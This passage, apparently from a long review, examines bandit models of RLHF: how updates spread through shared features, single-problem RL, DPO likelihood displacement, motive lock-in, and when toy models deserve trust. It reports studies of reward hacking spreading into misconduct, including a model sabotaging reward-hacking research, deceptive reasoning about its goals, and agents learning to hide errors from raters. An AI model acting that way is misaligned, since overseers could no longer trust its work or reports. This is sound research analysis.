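π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of weights that all prompts share. Suppose training samples response y to prompt x, and its advantage is A. A policy-gradient update moves the weights by

αA · (φ(x, y) − φ̄(x)),

where α is the learning rate and φ̄(x) is the policy's average features on that prompt. The score θ · φ(x′, y′) of any other response y′ to any other prompt x′ then changes by

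αA · φ(x′, y′) · (φ(x, y) − φ̄(x)).

If each prompt-response pair has its own feature, this product is zero for every other prompt, and the policy is tabular. Otherwise the change spreads to any response with similar features. Suppose one feature records whether a response shows its working, and training on one problem raises that feature's weight by 2. On a second problem, the model now shows its working 65 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. This is an improvement only if showing the working helps on the second problem. Such sharing presumably explains how some models in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments learned to switch tools for rules on which they had never tried switching.

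Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse a policy of this form. They prove that its shortfall from the best policy on new prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, provided that the prompts gradually cover the features. A bandit model that treats prompts separately can't provide such a guarantee. With sampled gradients, the bound has another term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the number of training steps, so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps. The theorem also assumes that the features stay fixed and that the true reward is linear in them.

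In a real network, training changes the features as well as the weights on them. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, separates the two effects. One part of each update depends on how similar the network's features are in two contexts, and the other depends on how those features change. Tomihari measured the similarity between samples on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B, so a large part of every update affects almost all other contexts.

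The part that depends on similarity is also crude. Suppose training rewards a response that contains the token y, and let p(v) be the probability that the model gave to each token v at that point. In another context with similarity c, the log-probability of v changes in proportion to

c · (1[v = y] − p(v)) + a constant,

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. If c is positive, this is always largest for the sampled token. Rewarding "therefore" in one proof raises "therefore" more than any other token in every similar context, even where the word makes no sense. Fine distinctions between contexts have to come from the other part of the update.

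Tomihari suggests that this effect makes models more confident and so less varied, because the tokens that get reinforced are mostly ones the model already favoured. The argument is incomplete for methods that subtract a baseline, because responses that score below average then have a negative advantage, and the same effect lowers the probability of the sampled token.

### Learning from a single problem

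Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, made language model training as much like a bandit problem as possible. They trained instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, OLMo and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on a single mathematics problem. In each round the model wrote one response, and a program gave it a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The update used that reward directly, with no baseline and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

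LLaMA solved one of the training problems, a word problem about a school nurse, about 10 per cent of the time at first. After about 200 rounds, it solved the problem every time. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the whole test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from about 2 per cent to about 40 per cent. Qwen's test accuracy rose by as much as 50 percentage points. Hu and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time:

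| Setup | Accuracy on the training problem | Accuracy on the test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Basic setup, LLaMA | Reached 100% in about 200 rounds | Rose to about 40% |
| Four responses per round, LLaMA | Reached 100% in about 100 rounds | About the same |
| GRPO-style advantages | Reached 100%, with more variation between LLaMA runs | No better, with more fluctuation |
| Problem that LLaMA rarely solved | Reached 100% in about 400 rounds | Rose, then fell below its starting level |
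| Basic setup, OLMo | Reached 100% | Did not improve |
| Rewards of 0 and −1, LLaMA and Qwen | Fell to nearly 0% | Fell |

The results on the training problem mostly match what bandit theory predicts. One response per round was enough to learn the best action. Sampling four responses per round halved the number of rounds but doubled the total number of responses, from about 200 to about 400. A problem that the model solved less than 5 per cent of the time took longer to learn, which fits the earlier result that training strengthens rare successes slowly.

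The bandit model does not account for the changes in test accuracy. It gives each prompt its own arms, so training on one problem would not affect accuracy on any other. Test accuracy rose for two models and stayed flat for OLMo, even though OLMo learned the training problem just as well. With the rarely solved problem, the drop in test accuracy usually came at about the time the model mastered the training problem. GRPO-style advantages prevented that drop in two of the LLaMA runs and three of the Qwen runs, but not in the others.

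One problem can't teach a model much mathematics. Another of the training problems asks for the degree of a polynomial, and knowing its answer doesn't help with geometry. The update more likely strengthened the model's existing general habits, such as working through a problem in steps and stating the answer in a form that the checker accepts. LLaMA's starting score of 2 per cent suggests that many of its early failures had little to do with mathematics. Hu and colleagues did not include a run that rewarded only the format of the answer, so their experiments can't separate the effects of these two habits. This is an RLVR result, and we shouldn't expect one comparison to teach a model human preferences in the same way. However, training on one prompt affects others because they share a network, not because of the kind of reward.

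### Why subtracting 1 from every reward broke training

The failure with rewards of 0 and −1 is surprising because these are the original rewards minus a constant baseline of 1, and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the exact gradient, even in a shared network. Hu and colleagues note that such a shift barely affects bandit algorithms, but they don't explain why it affected their models.

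Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the individual sampled updates but not their average. With no baseline, each round moves the parameters in the direction R · ∇ log π(y), so a reward of zero produces no update apart from the small KL penalty. Suppose the model is right 10 per cent of the time. If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, one round in ten makes a correct response more likely, and the other nine do nothing. If correct responses earn 0 and wrong ones earn −1, nine rounds in ten make a wrong response less likely, and the tenth does nothing.

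In a small tabular problem with one correct response and one wrong one, the log odds of the correct response rise by 1.8 times the learning rate in one round out of ten under the first scheme, and by 0.2 times the learning rate in nine rounds out of ten under the second. Both average 0.18 times the learning rate per round, but the second scheme's updates vary less, so sampling noise alone can't explain the failure.

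Sampling noise and shared parameters together probably can. A language model almost never writes the same long response twice, so each wrong response is rare and produces a nearly full-size update. If correct and wrong responses produce updates of similar size, the second scheme makes nine times as many updates. In a tabular policy, most of each update would fall on the wrong response's own parameter and do no harm. In a network, the update also lowers the probability of tokens and habits that correct responses also use. These side effects cancel only on average, over far more samples than a few hundred rounds provide.

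The process also has no natural end, because a response's log-probability can fall forever, whereas raising its probability has less and less effect as it approaches 1. If the model drifts into a state where every answer is wrong, a reward of −1 keeps pushing it away from whatever it has just written, with no information about what would be better, while a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged. This fits the training curves, which fluctuated heavily and stayed close to −1.

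GRPO divides each update by the response's length, which may have made things worse if the simplified version did the same. The penalty per token would be 0.01 for a wrong response of 100 tokens but 0.001 for one of 1,000 tokens, so training would favour long wrong answers over short ones. Responses in these experiments were limited to 1,024 tokens, and a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer fails.

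None of these explanations has been tested directly, but one comparison narrows them down. In the runs with GRPO-style advantages, updates also lowered the probability of wrong responses, yet the model still mastered the problem. Negative updates therefore seem dangerous mainly when no positive updates balance them. Even then, they may not always do harm, since Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising wrong answers improved pass@k.

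Subtracting the group's average reward makes the two schemes identical, so RLOO and GRPO avoid this failure. The failure could matter for preference training without a baseline, because human comparisons don't determine the overall level of a learned reward. Two reward models that agree on every comparison could then train very different policies.

### How DPO can make the preferred response rarer

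DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability shrinks by a larger factor. This never happens when a tabular policy is trained on a single comparison. Each gradient step raises the preferred response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the preferred response becomes more likely.

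With shared features, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

(φ(preferred) − φ̄) · (φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)),

and this can be negative. Suppose a user asks for help with something harmful. The model can refuse briefly, refuse with a long lecture, or comply. Labellers prefer the brief refusal to the lecture, and nobody compares either with complying. Suppose also that the network has a single adjustable feature, which measures how strongly a response refuses.

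| | Brief refusal (preferred) | Lecture (rejected) | Complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of refusal | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After DPO, separate parameters | 83% | 2% | 15% |
| After DPO, one shared feature | 21% | 0.5% | 78% |

In both trained policies, the brief refusal is about 44 times as likely as the lecture, up from 6 times, so DPO's loss is the same for both. But the second policy can favour the brief refusal over the lecture only by refusing less strongly in general. That makes complying more likely than either refusal, although no labeller asked for it. This example is extreme, because a real network has thousands of features and could learn to be brief instead. The risk is greatest when the preferred and rejected responses are so alike that they differ mainly in how strongly they show a feature they share.

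In 2024, Razin and other researchers studied this drop in probability under DPO and called it likelihood displacement. According to Tomihari, they emphasised the role of the network's last layer, which turns features into token probabilities. Ren and Sutherland described a related problem, the squeezing effect, which comes from lowering the probability of a response the model would hardly ever write.

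Squeezing is easiest to see at a single token position. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, each token has its own parameter, and the last token belongs to the rejected response. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 that lowers the last token's log-probability also raises every other token's parameter in proportion to its current probability. The new probabilities are 68, 25, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The most likely token gains eight percentage points, mostly from the second and third tokens. If the preferred response contains either of those two at that position, the update makes that response less likely too.

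Squeezing happens because a response is a series of separate choices, and it doesn't require shared features. When DPO compares whole responses as single arms, the terms that cause squeezing cancel between the preferred and rejected responses. Once the two texts diverge, the terms no longer cancel because the model is choosing tokens in different contexts.

Sampling from the current policy offers some protection from both problems, and Ren and Sutherland also pointed to advantages of such on-policy training. In the refusal example, suppose a reward model gives the brief refusal 1, the lecture 0.5 and complying 0. The average reward is 0.65, and the policy-gradient update to the refusal feature is proportional to

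0.6 × 1 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 2 × (−0.15) + 0.3 × 0 × (−0.65) = 0.18.

This is positive, so the model refuses more often. The policy complies in many of its own samples, and the low scores of those samples reduce the probability of complying. This protection depends on the reward model scoring complying correctly, even though the comparison in the example doesn't cover complying. The protection may be another reason fresh samples helped in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

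### Motives that earn the same reward

Sharing also raises the question of which disposition training reinforces when more than one would produce the same behaviour. A model might write the same code because it is disposed to help the user or because it is disposed to get a high score, and the reward would be the same either way. The difference matters later, in situations where helping and scoring well require different actions.

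Geodesic Research, a group that studies how to prepare models so that good dispositions survive reinforcement learning, built a toy model of this problem in 2026. Geodesic's model describes the policy as a mixture,

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + w₃π₃(y | x),

in which each πᵢ is a fixed pattern of behaviour that stands for one motive. Training changes only the weights w, which follow a softmax. One motive usually fails at the task. An aligned motive and a misaligned motive both usually succeed during training, but the misaligned one behaves badly elsewhere.

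Each motive is now an arm, and its reward is the average reward of the actions it produces. The aligned and misaligned motives earn the same average reward, so whichever starts with the larger share increases its lead, as happens with equally good responses. If the misaligned motive starts ahead, long enough training makes the model almost entirely misaligned. Swapping the two motives' starting shares does not change the success curve during training at all. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different starting shares were also indistinguishable on the training task but behaved differently outside it.

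Sampling also makes the outcome partly random. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded actions at equal probabilities and used sampled updates, separate runs ended with different probabilities for the two actions, depending on which actions they sampled early. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the differences between runs.

Under a KL penalty, the Gibbs policy normally keeps equally good responses in their reference proportions. The penalty can't do the same for two motives that produce the same text on the training prompts, because it compares only the text that the trained and reference models produce on those prompts. Shifting weight from one motive to the other doesn't change the penalty.

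Geodesic also considered motives or strategies with unequal rewards. An honest approach solves 80 per cent of tasks, while cheating always passes the checker, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. Huang and colleagues' coverage collapse example uses the same rewards, but here the developer prefers the lower-scoring option. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first, but switches to cheating with enough further training. With sampled updates, the model discovers cheating early in some runs, even from a starting point that would be safe under exact gradients.

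The same reasoning can favour alignment. Geodesic points out that a model with a scheming motive may occasionally defect and lose reward, so a sincere motive could overtake the scheming one from far behind. This is slow if the difference in reward is small. Suppose only those two motives exist, the sincere one starts at 10 per cent, and defections lower the scheming one's average reward by 0.02. With exact gradients, the sincere motive reaches 50 per cent after about 330 units of time, where a unit is one step at a learning rate of 1. It would take about 7 units if the gap in reward were 1.

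The group says the bandit model "definitely" doesn't prove that language models behave this way. It has one task and a handful of options, and its exact dynamics depend on the softmax. A real model may also have no single motive for an action, and training might change the motives as well as their weights. The bandit model also leaves out any awareness of training, whereas a capable language model may know about its training and respond to it, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when a model became more sensitive to its grader's preferences during reinforcement learning.

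### Testing whether training selects policies

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that are close to such a mixture. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 short transcripts of multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half the transcripts came from a character named Alice, who answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. The other half came from Bob, who did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

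They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The model answered as Alice every time. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original Gemma's 65 per cent, while accuracy on B questions, which were identical apart from the label, fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on B questions produced the opposite result.

A bandit model with separate arms for each prompt would predict no change on B questions, while one whose arms are Alice and Bob predicts the result almost exactly. The second model also predicts that accuracy on A questions will double, because Alice's share doubles. In the main experiment it rose by only about 60 per cent, but the researchers measured accuracy by always taking the most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. When they sampled answers normally in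 a preliminary run, accuracy doubled from 30 to 60 per cent.

The pattern also appeared in Qwen, Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and in a version where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. In a larger experiment with six types of question, training on any three taught the model to refuse the other three. In another, with questions labelled by year, training on 2025 questions improved the answers to those but not to 2026 or 2027 ones, and further training on 2026 questions still didn't help with 2027. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would therefore not improve its answers to newer ones.

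Geodesic cites the Alice and Bob experiment as a demonstration of its own model's dynamics, but the experiment supports only part of the argument. Alice earns more than Bob on A questions, so the experiment shows that training selects the policy with the higher reward. It doesn't test the result proved by Barzdukas and colleagues, that among equally rewarded policies the one with the head start pulls ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues did test equal rewards, using the numbers 1 and 2, and training mostly favoured the number the base model already preferred. However, choosing between two digits is very different from choosing between two motives.

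Evidence from ordinary training suggests that starting dispositions matter, but not that they always lock in. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prediction rule borrowed from population genetics. It forecasts how common a behaviour will become from how common it was after supervised fine-tuning and how much advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, the rule is

dR/dt = k · σ,

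where σ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group of responses and k is a constant that the developers fitted on a single run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones, better than a prediction based on pass@k alone. This is one of the best quantitative successes for bandit-style reasoning in realistic training.

This success doesn't extend to predicting lock-in. The equation for R follows if each behaviour's share p grows at the rate k · p · A/σ, because the average of A² is σ². Under that rule, two behaviours with the same advantage grow by the same percentage and keep their original ratio, whereas under the tabular softmax rule the more common one grows by a larger percentage. Predictions about tied motives therefore depend on which rule applies, and experiments on reward gains can't settle that. Geodesic lists other ways of parameterising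 the policy as an open question.

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave models about the size of o4-mini extra training on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI, then put them through a realistic version of later training. The two groups behaved differently in tests close to the training data. In ordinary chat, they behaved about equally well, and in agentic tasks neither differed from models trained without the extra documents. In tests less similar to the training data, more reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the models' starting disposition.

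*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models trained to have a particular character. Later reinforcement learning often eroded a trained preference for America, even in runs that still rewarded the model for following its written principles, but a trained preference for cheese mostly survived. Some models that had learned the same rules for different reasons became about equally harmful when training then rewarded them for complying with harmful requests under certain conditions. Neither simple persistence nor simple lock-in explains all of these results.

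### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or checker instead of doing the task. In a tabular model, rewarding one exploit makes only that exploit more common. In language models, a tendency to hack can carry over to new tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, including DeepSeek V3 with R1 and Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B. In environments unlike those used in training, the trained models exploited loopholes 32 to 170 per cent more often. Training also changed the models in other ways, so some of the increase may come from greater skill at finding loopholes.

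More worryingly, hacking may spread to other kinds of misconduct. In November 2025, Anthropic reported this in models that learned to hack coding tasks taken from its production training. Misaligned behaviour rose sharply once a model learned to hack, but not in runs where the model never did. One of these models, working as a coding agent on the research project's own code, tried to sabotage the research on preventing reward hacking. Models also reasoned deceptively about their goals when asked simple questions about them.

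Three remedies worked, according to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training with human feedback, and "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is especially hard to represent in a bandit model, because the language model takes the same action and gets the same reward whether or not the prompt permits the exploit, but what it learns about other situations depends on that permission.

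The result has been replicated less consistently in open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used OLMo and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models reliably learned to hack, but they behaved very badly in only some misalignment tests and only some runs. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports hacking without severe misalignment.

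Black and colleagues also found that with a KL penalty, models learned to hack while their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that when responses use the same exploit and earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their original proportions relative to one another. A base model's reasoning usually describes an honest attempt, so responses that combine the exploit with honest-sounding reasoning would stay more common than those whose reasoning openly describes the exploit. Models trained without the penalty were more misaligned in other tests.

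How readily hacking spreads from one problem to another depends heavily on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. In fine-tuning experiments, hacking spread between problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. The researchers suspect that this is why they had trouble getting Qwen 3 to hack through reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues' experiments showed a similar difference between OLMo and the other models, with the same training carrying over in some networks but not in others.

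Changes that any reinforcement learning would cause can also be mistaken for effects of reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarding hacks made one of the models lie more often in a standard test, but so did training it on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had designed to be hackable. Without that comparison, the extra lying would have looked like misconduct spreading from reward hacking.

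Good behaviour can spread in the same way. OpenAI added a small share of data that rewarded beneficial traits to a model's standard reinforcement learning, and reported that alignment improved broadly outside that data.

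## When is a simplified model worth trusting in alignment?

How far we can trust a simplified model depends on what we use it for. A bandit example can disprove a general claim about training even if it resembles no real language model. A proof that a system is safe must meet a much higher standard, because it may be worthless if a single assumption fails once the system is in use. Economists and biologists have long relied on simple models with false assumptions, and philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of when this is reasonable.

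### How can an unrealistic model explain anything?

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation is a standard example of a simplified model. Schelling asked readers to scatter two kinds of coin over an 8 × 8 grid, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if, say, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The reader moves each of the other coins to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and repeats this until no coin has to move. Sharply segregated neighbourhoods tend to form, even though the rule doesn't require any coin to be in a local majority. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

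No real city works like Schelling's model of segregation. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, conclude that the model explains how segregation could arise but doesn't establish how it arose in Chicago or Detroit. They call this "how-possibly" understanding. It is valuable when people believe that something must be true, such as that segregation must come from racist attitudes. A toy model can also lead to a better one. One model of incomes treats people like colliding gas molecules that exchange all their money when they meet. When other researchers changed it so that people save a fraction of their money, it matched income data more closely.

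"How-actually" understanding requires the model to be at least approximately true, under some reasonable interpretation of its simplifications. A model meets this requirement most easily when it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is false, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and calculate a more accurate orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues call such models embedded. They call Schelling's model autonomous, because we have no established theory for correcting it.

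Bandit models of RLHF fall between the two. The policy-gradient formula holds for any network, so theorists who give each response its own parameter know exactly what they are leaving out, which is the effect of each update on every other response. But they have no general theory for predicting the size of that effect in a particular network. Geodesic's model of competing motives is closer to Schelling's, because researchers have no established theory of motives in networks that they could use to correct it.

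Sugden asks what justifies inferences from a model to the world, since they go beyond what the model proves. Suppose that in the model, cause F produces result R. If we observe both F and R in the world, we have some reason to think that F produces R there too. If we observe only F, we can predict R, and if we observe only R, we can infer F, though other causes might also produce R.

Inferring from a model to the real world is more reasonable, according to Sugden, when the model describes a world that could be real, given what we know about causes. Sugden compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as such people would. The model's assumptions also have to fit together. A bandit model would fail this test if it gave each prompt-response pair its own parameter, which rules out generalisation, but was then used to draw conclusions about how the policy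 behaves on new prompts.

### When differently simplified models agree

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as we would like, so biologists must choose what to sacrifice. To test whether a result depends on a particular simplification, Levins proposed studying several models that simplify the problem differently but share a central assumption. Agreement between the models suggests that the result doesn't depend on the simplifications that differ between them.

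Levins also gives an example of a result that fails this test. Ecologists had derived the claim that a high breeding rate leads to a smaller average population from a standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r is the breeding rate and K is the number that the environment can support. Subtracting a term px for losses to outside predators can reverse the result. For constant K and r greater than p, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is higher when r is higher.

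A more robust result is that a pesticide that kills both predators and their prey makes the prey more common relative to the predators. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) starts with a simple model in which the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is rb/m. Here r is the prey's growth rate, m is the predators' death rate, and b measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so this ratio falls. Adding a limit on the prey population removes the endless cycles that the simple model predicts, but the pesticide still favours the prey. It also favours the prey after adding a limit on how much each predator can eat.

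We can test results about training in the same way. In the earlier example with two equally good responses, they start at 20 and 10 per cent, and a useless response has the other 70 per cent. The table compares three ways of updating the policy:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Useless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Gradient on one softmax parameter per response, late in training | 0.98 | 0.02 | Nearly 0 |
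| Each probability grows in proportion to itself times its advantage | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gradient directly on the probabilities | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

The prediction that the useless response disappears is robust because it holds in every case. Whether one good response crowds out the other depends on the rule. That prediction fails under the second rule, which resembles the Beam developers' rule, and the third rule reverses it. Under the third rule, both good responses gain the same amount of probability because they earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities shrinks. The same doubt applies to forecasts about equally rewarded motives.

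Researchers disagree about how much agreement between models proves. Weisberg describes Orzack and Sober's objection that if every model in a set is false, their agreement is no evidence that the shared result is true. He replies that comparing the models shows that the result will follow if the structure they share is present in the world and nothing else overrides it. We still have to find out whether that structure is present.

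*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) explains why models are unlike measuring instruments. Someone who gets the same surprising weight on scales from several manufacturers can reasonably believe it, because their weight causes all the readings. Nothing similar makes a set of false models agree. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this criticism but argues that each successful check can still raise our confidence somewhat. High confidence would require showing that every false assumption is independent of the others.

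Many theorems about RLHF assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the set of candidate rewards includes the true one. If either assumption were badly wrong, all of these theorems would be in doubt, so having many of them gives us only limited confidence.

### Four uses with different standards

A counterexample only has to be a case that the claim covers. For example, Huang and colleagues' simulation of coverage collapse has only one prompt and 102 responses, but it refutes the claim that policy gradient will quickly find the best response whenever the base model produces it fairly often. A defender can exclude the simulation by restricting the claim to language models, where responses share parameters, but then needs a reason to think that sharing parameters prevents the collapse.

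Some economists read Schelling's model purely as a counterexample to the view that segregation requires deliberate policy or strong prejudice. Sugden thinks Schelling was also proposing an explanation, because Schelling spent so much time describing real people, such as baseball players choosing where to sit in a cafeteria.

A simplified model can explain a result of real training only if the cause it proposes is present in that training. Geodesic's account of how motives become locked in requires networks to contain something like separate motives that training can strengthen or weaken, and the group says its model doesn't show this. Observing the effect alone is weak evidence for a mechanism. If a language model's responses become less varied, the cause could be drift between equally good responses, small reward differences that a weak penalty magnifies, or updates that spread through shared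 parameters. AI researchers have an advantage over Schelling here because they can remove a suspected cause and rerun the training.

A numerical law needs to predict data that wasn't used to choose its formula, and to predict it better than simpler formulas do. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula for the gold reward correctly predicted the results at much larger n in advance. But when they fitted similar curves to the proxy reward and extended them to larger KL divergences, the predictions were consistently too low. They also warned that their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

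Simpler alternatives to a model's prediction can be hard to rule out. Aouad and colleagues' prediction that gold reward grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, fits only slightly better than log M in most of their tests. A log M curve drawn to match √(log M) at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the ends of the range they tested, is only 4 per cent higher at 30 million. An experiment with a hundred times as much data might therefore not distinguish the two, though the difference would hardly matter for most practical purposes.

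A safety guarantee is the most demanding use of a simplified model, because every assumption behind it has to hold in deployment. If a guarantee depends on ten independent assumptions, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. A theorem may still be roughly right when an assumption is slightly wrong, but someone has to prove that separately.

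A guarantee may be of little use even when all its assumptions hold. The regret bound for greedy sampling contains a constant so large at weak penalties that the bound rules out almost nothing. A guarantee also covers only the quantity in the theorem. If raters can't see the errors an agent hides, a proof that training achieves nearly the highest possible rating also implies that the agent will learn to hide errors whenever doing so raises its rating.

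### The case for and against formal theory

Some alignment researchers want guarantees despite these difficulties. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a research group developing a mathematical theory of agents, known as the learning-theoretic agenda. The group aims to analyse the threats from unaligned AI rigorously and to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. These methods would apply to far more general agents than a bandit learner.

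One argument for this work is that experiments can test only the systems we already have, while a theorem covers any system that meets its conditions, including one too dangerous to test. Another is that formal statements are more precise. Petillo's introduction to an interview with Kosoy mentions questions such as whether seeking power is a default consequence of wanting things. Anyone can discuss questions framed this way, but disagreements become a clash of intuitions that nobody can settle. If the question is stated formally, the two sides can at least see which assumption they disagree about.

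Support for theory has been uneven. Kosoy sought money on the funding site Manifund to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project and chose 60 projects, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. The project and its partners made £27 million available for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. On the project's website, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser calls approaches that seek provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental".

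Critics object that formal language can lead people to conclusions that nobody has proved. Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that people wrongly picture a trained network as wanting reward. In a policy-gradient update, reward is a number the training algorithm uses to scale a change to the network. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the response, and that computation need not represent reward.

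Bandit theorems support Turner's distinction. Their "learner", which earns high reward, is the whole training process, which may include fitting a reward model and choosing which comparisons to collect. The language model is only the policy this process produces. A proof that the learner earns nearly the highest possible reward therefore doesn't show that the language model wants reward.

Theorists can reply that their results describe behaviour, and that a policy with high expected reward has that reward regardless of its motives. This is enough if developers care only about prompts like those in training, but motives can matter on unfamiliar prompts. Turner's argument also doesn't rule out that a capable model could learn about its grader and come to pursue high scores deliberately, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

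Other researchers use toy models mainly to decide what to test, which doesn't require the model to be true. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) partly took this approach in *SCOPE-RL* to study the loss of entropy during RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added 64 responses, sampled at a different temperature, to each batch of about 4,100. Correct responses sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while wrong ones made it fall faster than in ordinary training. At a low temperature, these effects reversed.

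They then analysed a tabular softmax policy with rewards of 0 or 1. They proved that when training on correct responses lowers entropy, sampling at a slightly higher temperature slows the fall, but they did not prove that it makes entropy rise. They used this result to design a method that adds correct responses sampled at a high temperature when entropy is below a target, and at a low temperature when it is above. The method beat GRPO on three models, by 2.0 to 3.2 points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. The theorem assumes that a response either passes or fails, so it doesn't directly cover learned rewards.

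### Was the prediction made before the data?

Wang and colleagues proved this theorem after seeing the effect of temperature, so that observation can't count as a test of it. The benchmark gains came later, but they test the method, which might work for reasons outside the theorem. The theorem also covers only correct responses, so it doesn't explain the opposite effect of wrong ones. All three models belong to the Qwen family, which responded differently from Llama and OLMo in several experiments described earlier.

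The same team often develops a theory, tests it and decides whether to publish. If the experiment disagrees with the theory, the team can revise the theory, change the experiment or drop the project. Readers may then mostly see theories that passed their authors' own tests.

Suppose researchers develop 100 theories, of which 20 are right, and experiments confirm 90 per cent of the right ones. If each theory predicts only whether some quantity will rise or fall, experiments might also confirm half of the wrong ones by chance. Researchers who publish only the confirmed theories will then publish 58, of which only 18 are right. If each theory instead predicts a number or a threshold that a wrong theory would match only 5 per cent of the time, they will publish 22, of which 18 are right.

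We can't tell how strong this bias is in RLHF research, because abandoned projects leave little record. Some failures do get published. Swamy and colleagues published a theorem that predicted no advantage for online training alongside experiments that found one, and Aphale and Liu reported that their entropy measure worked poorly on a second model. Researchers can reduce the bias by writing down their predictions before an experiment and publishing the failures. A test by another team on a different family of models would be more convincing.

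### Would a simpler idea predict the same thing?

A successful prediction is weak evidence for a theory if a trivial rule would have made it too. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with noisy checkers, the formula uses J, which equals 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Ranking the settings by J is therefore the same as ranking them by the sum of the two error rates. Anyone who expected more errors to do more harm would have predicted most of the ranking without bandit theory. The theory's correct prediction that training would start to make the model worse when J fell below zero is stronger evidence for it.

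The right baseline depends on the claim. A forecast of how much a run will improve could be compared with the average improvement in earlier runs, or with a straight line through the first few measurements. A claim about which starting model will learn best could be compared with a ranking by each model's current score. The Beam developers, for example, showed that their rule predicted gains better than pass@k alone.

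It also helps to ask what anyone would do differently if the prediction were false. A reader of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a theory paper posted by Kosoy, asked why someone trying to solve alignment for superintelligent AI would need to invent it. A theorist can reasonably answer that later results will build on a paper with no immediate use. That is a reason to fund the work, but not yet to rely on it when deciding how to train a model.

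Some bandit results already bear on developers' decisions. The finding that low reward variance slows training gives developers more reason to look beyond accuracy when choosing a reward model. The finding that resetting the reference policy protects rare good responses gives them more reason to accept the extra risk of overoptimisation that resets bring. By contrast, the sharper analysis of greedy sampling was a mathematical advance, but its constant is still far too large for developers to use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.
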